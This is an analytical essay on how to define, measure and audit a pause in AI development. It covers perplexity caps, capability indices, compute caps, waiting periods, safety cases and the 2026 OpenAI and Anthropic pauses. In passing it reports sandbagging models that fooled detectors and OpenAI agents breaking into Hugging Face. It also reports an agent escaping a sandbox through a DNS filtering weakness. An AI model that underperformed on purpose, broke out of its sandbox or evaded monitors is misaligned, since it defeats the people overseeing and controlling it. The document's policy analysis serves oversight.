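His main argument is that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large dataset. If so, the predictor's quality is a natural thing to limit. Perplexity, which measures that quality, also improves when a company finds a better algorithm, and a FLOP count misses that improvement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less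 than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Loss has another advantage over the 2023 wording, because developers can predict it fairly well before a large run by extrapolating from small ones. They are much worse at predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do. When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

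Companies would have to agree on the limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

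### What perplexity leaves out

A perplexity score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "groundwater" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16. Another splits it into "ground" and "water" and gives each part 1/4. Both assign the whole word the same probability, since 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a researcher's notes, therefore rules out comparisons between models with different vocabularies. Averaging over characters instead of tokens mostly solves this. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published values may not correct for the change.

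The choice of test text matters too. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of measurement, partly because newer models train more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Their perplexities on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, so using code as the test text probably didn't distort OpenAI's graph much. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but it used different data and units, so outsiders can compare only its shape with that of OpenAI's curve. A common test text would allow a direct comparison, as long as nobody trained on it.

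The most serious objection is that perplexity ignores post-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, but on the Epoch index GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, 26 points more than GPT-4. OpenAI made most of that progress by rewarding models for solving problems and letting them reason at length before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described this risk in January 2025, when governments were basing their laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to more capable AI.

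Kaplan makes the same point with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, in numbers that Faisal reports:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

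A cap on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov estimates that open models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 index points a year, while the best open models overall gained 13.3. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would slow progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and a good reason for doubt is that these models came from a period without a cap, whereas companies under one would move money and staff into post-training. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Kaplan expects this shift and considers it dangerous because he thinks heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes a model more likely to depart from what people intended. He cites evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents with AI agents.

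A company could also make its perplexity look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler method is to mix the model's predictions with 10% random noise. The probability of each correct token then falls to about nine-tenths of what it was, and the log-perplexity rises by

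−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

This would move a model from 0.76 to about 0.87, close to GPT-4.5, and cancel almost five years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. The token the model ranks first would hardly ever change. An auditor with full access could spot noise this crude, but Kaplan thinks companies could get a similar effect by adjusting the training, at almost no cost.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing the better of two models. This is because perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. If two models each choose between two tokens ten times, one that gives the correct token a probability of 51% every time is always right and has a perplexity of 1.96. One that gives the correct token 99% nine times and 30% once makes a mistake, but has a better (lower) perplexity of 1.14. This matters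 less for a pause than the post-training problem, because a regulator would be looking for large differences between models.

### Benchmark indices

An index of test scores measures the finished model, so it includes the gains from post-training. The difficulty is that tests wear out. Once every new model scores 95% on a test, it no longer separates them, and the harder test that replaces it has no scores for old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test at the same time, from all the available results. Its formula for a model's expected score is

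score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and an *s* of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, through other models that took both.

Epoch AI's capability scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.2 scores 21% higher than GPT-4 on this scale, but its score would be more than twice GPT-4's if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead. A legal trigger of "a 10% increase" would therefore depend on an arbitrary zero point. A trigger in points avoids this problem, though scores can shift as tests are added. Anthropic's internal version gives o3 149 points, compared with 146.8 in the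 public list.

Companies have long had reasons to train models to do well on the tests, since high scores attract customers. Under a capability limit, they would sometimes want low scores instead. If the rule restricted jumps, a company would want its current model to score high and its next one low, so that the step between them looked small. An index based on a single average could also hide a specialised advance, since it would barely move if a model became much better at AI research but improved little at anything else. AI Futures Project therefore suggests an index that concentrates on risky abilities such as automating AI research, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for.

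Sandbagging is when a model does badly on purpose. A company can train a model to do this, and a sufficiently capable model might also do it on its own. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging by a company. They could train the model briefly on AI research tasks, since a hidden skill should return much faster than a missing one can be learned. They could also use other AI systems to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

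In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a game to test whether deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, can be detected. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Brief training on correct answers restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

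This result is more encouraging for a capability limit than it sounds, because an auditor doesn't have to prove deception and can record the score after the extra training. The company would object that the auditor had taught the model something new, so the rule would have to say how much training the test can include.

### Dangerous capabilities and breakout time

A limit can also name the harm it is meant to prevent, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or doing AI research without people. Many companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy set one at the point where a model could bring about a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. This threshold for a dangerous capability therefore depended on a jump in capability that OpenAI defined only by example,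 as the step from o1 to o3.

These thresholds are closer to what people fear than perplexity or an average score is, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that the model had. This caution required only some extra security. If it had required stopping development, the company would have had a much stronger reason to demand proof.

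Faisal reports that Kaplan's alternative to a loss cap combines several measures. Companies would track a general capability score after all training, test directly whether a model can evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. The combination would be harder to game than any single measure, but Kaplan would still have to say which results, taken together, should stop a company.

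A danger threshold can also come too late. If a pause allows everything just short of the dangerous level, a group that breaks the rules may need only a few weeks to cross it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed a similar problem using "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The negotiators wanted at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond. So they limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and about 5,000 working centrifuges at its main enrichment plant, well short of what a bomb would require.

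The AI equivalent would be to choose a dangerous level and set the legal limit far enough below it that a skilled, well-funded team would need, for example, two years to close the gap. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier advances by 16.6 index points a year. At that speed, a two-year margin is about 33 points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A secret team with few chips would be slower, so governments that controlled chips tightly could allow more capable models with a smaller margin.

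Breakout time best describes what a pause needs to control, because it accounts for better algorithms, stolen models and anything else that would help a cheat, but it is also the hardest to measure. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, and physicists knew roughly how fast a centrifuge works. Nobody knows how fast a secret AI team would progress, especially since the permitted models would help with its research, and more capable ones would help more. If someone published a much better training method, the limit would have to fall, perhaps below the level of models already in use. Governments could order companies to delete those models but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

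### Many small steps

Any rule about jumps has to say what happens when a company climbs gradually. Suppose a company must stop if a new model can complete tasks at least 10% longer than its predecessor could, judged by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Unlike points on an index, hours have a true zero, so the percentage means something. The company releases four models, each 8% better than the one before:

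| Model | Longest task | Increase over previous model | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 hours | | |
| First | 10.8 hours | 8% | 8% |
| Second | 11.7 hours | 8% | 17% |
| Third | 12.6 hours | 8% | 26% |
| Fourth | 13.6 hours | 8% | 36% |

Four successive gains of 8% compound to 1.08⁴ ≈ 1.36, an increase of 36%, without any model triggering the rule. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a company could present four copies from one long run as four models instead of running four separate projects.

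Companies also normally improve their models in small steps. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI went from 146.8 points with o3 in April 2025 to 148.8 with o3-pro, 150.0 with GPT-5, 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro and 152.0 with GPT-5.2 in December. No step was larger than two points, but together they came to more than five. OpenAI had no capability limit to evade, but a company that did could evade it by releasing models as it normally does.

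A smaller trigger would catch more of the steps, but measurement error limits how small it can be. GPT-5.2's uncertainty range is 149.0 to 157.0, so a two-point trigger could easily stop a company because of noise or miss a real advance. Comparing every model with the original works better and would stop the second release in the example. But a fixed comparison turns a rule about sudden jumps into a permanent ceiling, which companies may refuse even if they would accept a rule about jumps.

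### Which model to compare with

The choice of baseline can decide the result by itself. These are GPT-5.2's differences from other models on Epoch AI's list in December 2025:

| Baseline | GPT-5.2's difference in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, released by OpenAI a month earlier | +1.8 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model on the list | −2.0 |
| The original GPT-4 | +26.2 |

OpenAI could truthfully have described GPT-5.2 as a minor update, as no advance on the frontier or as an enormous leap, depending on what it was compared with. Critics of Boston University's hybrid virus had a similar argument about which parent virus to compare it with. Anthropic's phrase "advances the frontier" also doesn't specify the comparison.

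A rule that compares each company with its own last model lets weaker companies catch up only slowly, while the leader can keep advancing at the same permitted pace. If the baseline is the best model from any company, a follower can make a very large jump without breaking the rule. Under a 10% limit, two leaders could also take turns beating each other's latest model by 8%, so that both advance quickly without breaking the rule.

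Unreleased models further complicate the choice of baseline. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve belongs to its most capable internal system, which customers cannot use. If the baseline includes only public models, a company can raise it whenever it likes by releasing a model it already has. If it includes internal models, outsiders need access to find out what the baseline is. Old models also have to remain available, because auditors cannot run new tests on a baseline model that the company has deleted.

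### Tools and extra thinking time

A model's measured capability depends on how much computation it may use to answer. In a June 2026 No Priors interview, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticised the usual tables of test scores for leaving out how long a model may think. When OpenAI first presented o3, the model scored about 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and about 88% with 172 times as much computation. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the graphs on which companies show such results. Each equal step along the horizontal axis usually stands for ten times as much computation, so when the line climbs steadily, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computation as the last.

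A company could have its model tested with a short thinking time, receive approval and then pay to let it think for much longer. Epoch AI lists the thinking setting, such as "high" or "xhigh", beside many of its scores, and a legal limit would need to specify one too. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would not show the difference. OpenAI finds that it does not fall when a model reasons before answering.

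Tools have a similar effect. After the test, engineers can connect the model to a search engine, let it run programs or have many copies check each other's work. None of this changes the model's parameters, so under most definitions there is no new model to test. Evaluators can also miss abilities the model already has. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 article about Anthropic's safety testing of that model, argued that outside testers with limited access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later find, since users have more time and can apply techniques invented after the release.

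## Which AI work may continue during a pause

A pause can limit the work that makes the next model better, instead of measuring finished models. Companies would keep their chips and staff, so the drafters would have to decide what companies may do with them during the pause. Almost nobody wants safety research to stop, and paying customers expect their service to continue. But safety research, product development and serving customers can all contribute to a more capable model.

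Companies can often describe the same project in several ways. In the 2010s, researchers concerned about safety helped develop a way to train models to do what people wanted, using people's ratings of the models' behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT, and it is one reason chatbots became useful enough to sell. Similarly, a safety team testing whether a model can break into computer networks builds realistic hacking tasks that a computer can score automatically, and another team could use the same tasks to train a model to hack. In product development, an engineer who halves the cost of running a model for customers also halves the cost of using it to write training data.

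The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. A regulator who tries to separate the two will also know less about each project than the company does.

The label "safety" has already caused a dispute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this, called Superalignment, and disbanded it the following year. OpenAI then told US senators that the promise had covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. It had never defined safety work, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept the promise.

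### Work counts unless an exemption covers it

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a standard definition for laws or voluntary commitments that limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield want limits on these activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape the definition. They also want reasonable experts to agree in most cases on how to classify a project, even when they disagree about how much it helps improve AI.

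Westover and Sheffield point out that a definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet these requirements. They add exemptions for two reasons. Companies can use the exempt computing power to make AI safer, and giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

| Use of computing power | Counts as capabilities activity? | If disputes prove too hard |
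|---|---|---|
| Giving outsiders access to models | No | Still exempt |
| Narrow safety activities | No | Could lose the exemption |
| Narrow product development | No | Could lose the exemption |
| Everything else | Yes | Yes |

On a natural reading, the word "narrow" excludes work that improves models in general, so a company could not exempt training a much better programming model just because it sells a programming tool.

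Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI. This is the right preference for a rule that companies will try to get around. Wrongly counting one safety project mostly harms only that project, but if the definition wrongly exempts one kind of capabilities research, every company can move staff and chips into it.

Dropping the two narrow exemptions would force safety research to share a limited allowance with capabilities research, and a company in a race would probably favour the work that improved its models. Westover and Sheffield therefore treat dropping them as a fallback.

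They also think it matters little how the definition treats work that uses hardly any computing power. Auditors could then avoid many small arguments, but some valuable ideas take little computing power to find. AI Futures Project acknowledges that even if companies had to use all their computing power to serve customers, their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

The Washington think tank IFP would instead start by identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to serving customers, new applications or safety. All other research could continue, so this approach would interrupt useful work much less. It would also give companies a reason to describe dangerous research as a kind that isn't restricted. IFP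 leaves open whether to select the restricted research by its speed or by the kind of capability it develops.

### Auditing a compute cap

A compute cap limits how much of its computing power a company may use for capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check whether a company was complying with such a cap.

The company would first log every job on its chips. It would measure each job in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour) and record who ran it, on what type of chip and with which data. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent. The log would also show, for every use of a finished model, whether the output was later used for training.

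Because some chips are faster than others, the company would then convert its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate can decide whether the company is within its cap. Take a company that uses 10,000 new chips for capabilities research and 120,000 old ones for everything else. If a new chip counts as two old ones, capabilities research takes 20,000 of 140,000 units, or 14%. If it counts as three, the share is 30,000 of 150,000, or 20%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion rates.

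Next, AI systems and people would classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen define capabilities computing as work with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They describe the remaining research more loosely, as work with "minimal" side benefits for capabilities, so a project with a very small effect fits both categories. They accept that there are many borderline cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from exempt work.

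They also classify a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning as inference inside the company, which can count towards the cap.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The disclosure would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry serious penalties.

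They illustrate the idea with a company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with outputs that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, without such outputs | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
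| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. If the second row were not counted, a company could collect training data through its customer service and leave the computation out of the total.

Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

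### How a wrong label changes the share

Suppose a company under a 15% cap reports 15% of its computing power as capabilities research, 20% as safety research and 65% as everything else. Some of the safety research in fact helps the next model. The true capabilities share is then

reported capabilities share + (mislabelled fraction × safety share)

| Fraction of safety research that is really capabilities research | True capabilities share | Amount above the cap |
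|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | None |
| One tenth | 17% | 13% |
| One quarter | 20% | 33% |
| One half | 25% | 67% |

This can happen without anyone lying. If managers believe that a quarter of the safety budget is safety work with a useful side effect, they will report 15% and use 20%.

Mislabelling matters much more under a cap than before one. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has not cut back, other research takes only 4% of the total. If all of it were really capabilities research, the true capabilities share would be 70% instead of 66%. After the company has cut back, the same mislabelling would mean a true share of 31% instead of 20%. An auditor who practised on companies without a cap could therefore trust the labels too much.

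The AI Futures Project included this kind of leakage in an estimate it made in August 2026. It assumed that companies would spend 5% of their computing power on capabilities research and 25% on safety research, and that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. The safety research would therefore double the effective capabilities share, from 5% to 10%.

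To expose wrong labels, Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe about 30 exempt projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear. If capabilities research made up 10% of the exempt computing power, the chance of picking at least one such project would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If 2% of the work were mislabelled, a sample would have a 45% chance of including some of it. With a new sample every two weeks, even a small amount of mislabelled work would probably appear within a few months. But readers would still have to recognise it. The disclosures would present it as safety research, and the people who wrote them might believe that it was.

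### Gaps in the audit

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their system. Their diagram places five between the chips and the log, where they could make the log incomplete or false. In the other two, the company uses outside computing power or misclassifies capabilities research. Dean and Larsen worry most about these two, because a company can drift into either without telling an outright lie. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

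Some records would be incomplete even at an honest company, because some customers have a guarantee that the company will not keep their conversations. The log for those customers would show the amount of text but not the text itself, so an auditor could not read it to find out what the model was doing.

Executives could also lie, and staff could hide work from executives. Dean and Larsen expect a formal disclosure to help with the second problem, because a chief executive and board who might face penalties for a false statement will want to check it first.

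They argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, in which companies would gain a lot from errors in their favour. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An error of that size would weaken the cap but not make it useless, because 21% is still far below the 66% in their example.

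### What a 15% cap might achieve

In the AI Futures Project blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before the "intelligence explosion," a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster by doing AI research. They assume that the cap starts on time and that companies actually move their computing power to other uses. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

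They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Leicht is less attached to any particular mechanism, but he also wants people to work out the details now because he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version otherwise.

Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction. Progress would slow by less than that, because the company would keep its researchers, existing models and everything it had already learned.

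A percentage cap also loosens as a company grows. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, down from 660,000 before, but it could use 660,000 again once it owned 4.4 million. A cap on the number of chips would not loosen, though a company that had just ordered several million would fight it much harder. OpenAI's 2023 promise had the reverse problem because it applied to the computing power the company had at the time, so the share set aside for safety shrank as OpenAI bought more.

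### Publishing everything done as safety research

AI Futures Project has proposed a way to avoid judging which research is really about safety. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on research that they publish, or donate that computing power to AI safety non-profits. An auditor would mainly check that the research was published. A company that used this computing power for capabilities research would fund the work alone while all its competitors shared the benefit, so it would have little reason to do so.

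Requiring publication could also make the research worse. Safety researchers learn most about a company's newest models by working with the real models and code, and the company will not want them to use either if it then has to publish the results. AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals how the company designed its model. Researchers could ask an outside auditor for permission to withhold more. The auditor would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still made public.

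These exceptions bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, since the auditor must recognise progress on capabilities to insist on its release. The group would start with a minimum of 5%, which it considers low enough to tolerate even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. It would raise the figure to 25% only if the published work turned out to be mostly useful for safety.

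Another drawback is that publication spreads accidental discoveries. If a safety team finds a much better training method, developers everywhere can use it, including those in countries that have not joined the pause. The group argues for pacing in the United States partly because the American methods available for Chinese companies to steal would be less advanced. The publication rule works against that goal whenever safety research produces something useful for capabilities.

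As an alternative, AI Futures Project suggests keeping safety research private and having auditors estimate how much the company's main models would gain from it. The government could then raise or lower the safety minimum according to that gain. This would protect secrets better, but auditors would have to estimate the value of a discovery the company had not yet used.

### A minimum share for outside customers

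Alongside the 25% minimum for published safety research, AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. A minimum for customers lets companies keep earning money, and an auditor can check who received a service more easily than what a researcher hoped to learn.

If companies may keep serving customers during a pause, they could exploit this by training on the data that comes back. A company could hire another firm to run its models, produce training data and return the best of it. It could also train on the conversations of ordinary users. AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on any data they keep from serving customers. Under the second condition, companies would lose a source of improvement that many of them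 use today.

Companies could also do their research with one another's models. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to rule this out under a limit on internal use. The same exchange would weaken a required minimum for customer use. If two rivals each bought the other's service, both could report the work as serving an outside customer, even though all of it was AI research. Checking that the customers are real would not solve this, because each company would be a real customer of the other.

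A minimum of 100% would be the full pause that AI Futures Project suggested as a stopgap. Nobody would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, since neither could use the company's chips. But companies would lose the computing power for studying the models they already sell, and they could prepare for the pause by generating training data in advance.

### Limits on which models may help with research

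A waiting period restricts which models researchers may use as assistants. AI Futures Project suggests limiting AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier, while Anthropic has offered 14 days. At the recent pace of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch index, a nine-month wait would keep a company's AI assistants about 12 points behind the frontier, compared with about 0.6 points for a 14-day wait.

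The words "finished training" cause a problem that also arises with training runs. If a company fine-tunes a nine-month-old model today, it can call the model old even though an auditor could say that it finished training today. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who prefers limits on internal use, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) offer a different wording. It would allow models that are no more capable than those the company trained a certain number of months ago. Researchers could then switch to a new model that was cheaper but no better. But someone would again have to measure capability, and the company would want its newest model to score badly.

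An auditor would also have to decide which activities count as AI research. Using a model to write software for a company's payment system clearly doesn't count, but using one to speed up the software that runs models might. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgements with practice. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Westover and Sheffield reach much the same conclusion about the narrow exemptions in their definition.

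### Caps, waiting periods and safety cases

In November 2026, Hubinger argued for blocking the internal use of new models instead of moving computing power away from capabilities research. According to elifland and romeo, he was mostly discussing a system based on risk assessments. They compared the policies as separate rules, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

In August, AI Futures Project had already set out several arguments for waiting periods. A waiting period delays when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably also get new models before the company's researchers could use them, which would give society more time to respond. The rule has the greatest effect if AI is about to speed up its own development, and little effect if it is not. People who doubt that such a speed-up is coming could therefore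 accept a waiting period and expect to lose little.

A waiting period takes longer than a compute cap to have much effect. While people still do a good part of the research, limiting them to older AI assistants slows them only somewhat. A compute cap slows the work at once, because people and AI systems both need chips for their experiments. According to AI Futures Project's modelling, a waiting period allows faster progress than the group's proposed compute minimums while models are less capable, and slower progress once they are more capable.

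In their reply to Hubinger, elifland and romeo say they think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they may change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the waiting period's longer-term benefits. If one were much easier to introduce, they would support that one. So their disagreement with Hubinger is fairly narrow, and a government that could get only one of these policies would have no strong reason to hold out for the other.

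A waiting period would still require an audit, and would depend on much the same records as a compute cap. Lifland argues that inspectors would have to know about all of a company's chips to confirm that none were running a forbidden model, and would have to separate internal from external use. Otherwise the company could run its newest model on unmonitored chips.

A safety-case rule would judge the danger directly by requiring an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. AI Futures Project sees two main advantages over a fixed cap. First, a fixed-percentage cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Second, a safety-case rule allows a more precise response. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor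 loyal to itself, the useful step is to withdraw that model, which a cap on computing power does not require.

A company writes its safety case in words, so a skilled team can make a weak case sound convincing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider even a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit at least involves a definite number. AI Futures Project also worries that assessors who focus on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to invest in long-term safety research, and that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game.

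Safety-case rules do not remove the need for a cap or a ban. If a company fails to make its case, it has to stop the forbidden work, and Lifland argues that inspectors would then have to verify that none of its data centres were continuing it. He distinguishes rules that always apply, such as a constant cap, from rules that take effect only under certain conditions. A safety-case rule is conditional, but once it takes effect, enforcing it, like enforcing a cap, requires knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

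Each of these policies also leaves something unused that could speed up progress later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Under a compute cap, the overhang is the chips that a company could switch back to capabilities research as soon as the cap ended. Under a waiting period, it is the more capable models that researchers are not yet allowed to use. If a rule delays only training runs, researchers continue to find better methods, and a company can apply them all at once when it is allowed to train. Lifland adds that other developers could steal those methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still think a slowdown with an overhang is worth having unless the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They note that governments could reduce the burst by lifting the limits gradually.

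## What the AI pauses declared in 2026 covered

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026 and announced it publicly. No law required them to. Each company worded its own pause, decided what it covered and judged when to resume. Neither company wanted a general moratorium. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause undesirable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

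### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks "on our latest models intended for deployment". Its stated reasons were that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and that early evidence suggested a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

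Read as a contract, OpenAI's blog post covers rather little. Pre-training could continue because it is not reinforcement learning, and so could any work on older models. If deployment means release to customers, a model meant only for OpenAI's own researchers was not "intended for deployment" either. The company may well have stopped more than its wording required, since it was not writing a contract.

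OpenAI stopped other work under separate decisions that set no time limit. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to be moved to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work going first. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while the company did "smaller-scale training and evaluations". OpenAI did not say how much smaller, and under terms like these a company with three big runs planned could hold back the largest and start the other two.

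The public learned of OpenAI's two-week pause only after it had ended, which left outsiders little to check. OpenAI used "we" throughout its account and named no person or committee that had ordered the pause or could end it.

The same announcement contained a much more precise rule for interrupting individual runs. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff from the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. According to Fortune (2026), they must pause the run immediately if they can't, even if they are still unsure whether the problem is real.

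The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is another OpenAI model. The 2023 open letter similarly used GPT-4 as its point of comparison, but OpenAI has full access to both of the models it needs to compare.

### OpenAI's halt in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was working on a search task inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. It found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in which the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports OpenAI's disclosure.

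OpenAI responded by stopping training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its newest models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, five days after the escape.

Most proposals for a pause would let safety testing continue. OpenAI stopped evaluation because it was worried about what a model might do while running with tools, and a model can escape during a test as easily as during training. That reason doesn't apply to a pause that aims to stop models becoming more capable.

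OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Taken literally, this condition required only one new safeguard and a confident management. OpenAI went further and barred internet access for all frontier training before it restarted on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story.

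That story describes a halt to "training" but a restart of "reinforcement learning training" and internal inference. Pre-training may also have stopped and then restarted without a mention, or it may never have stopped. How much the halt slowed OpenAI down depends heavily on which of these happened.

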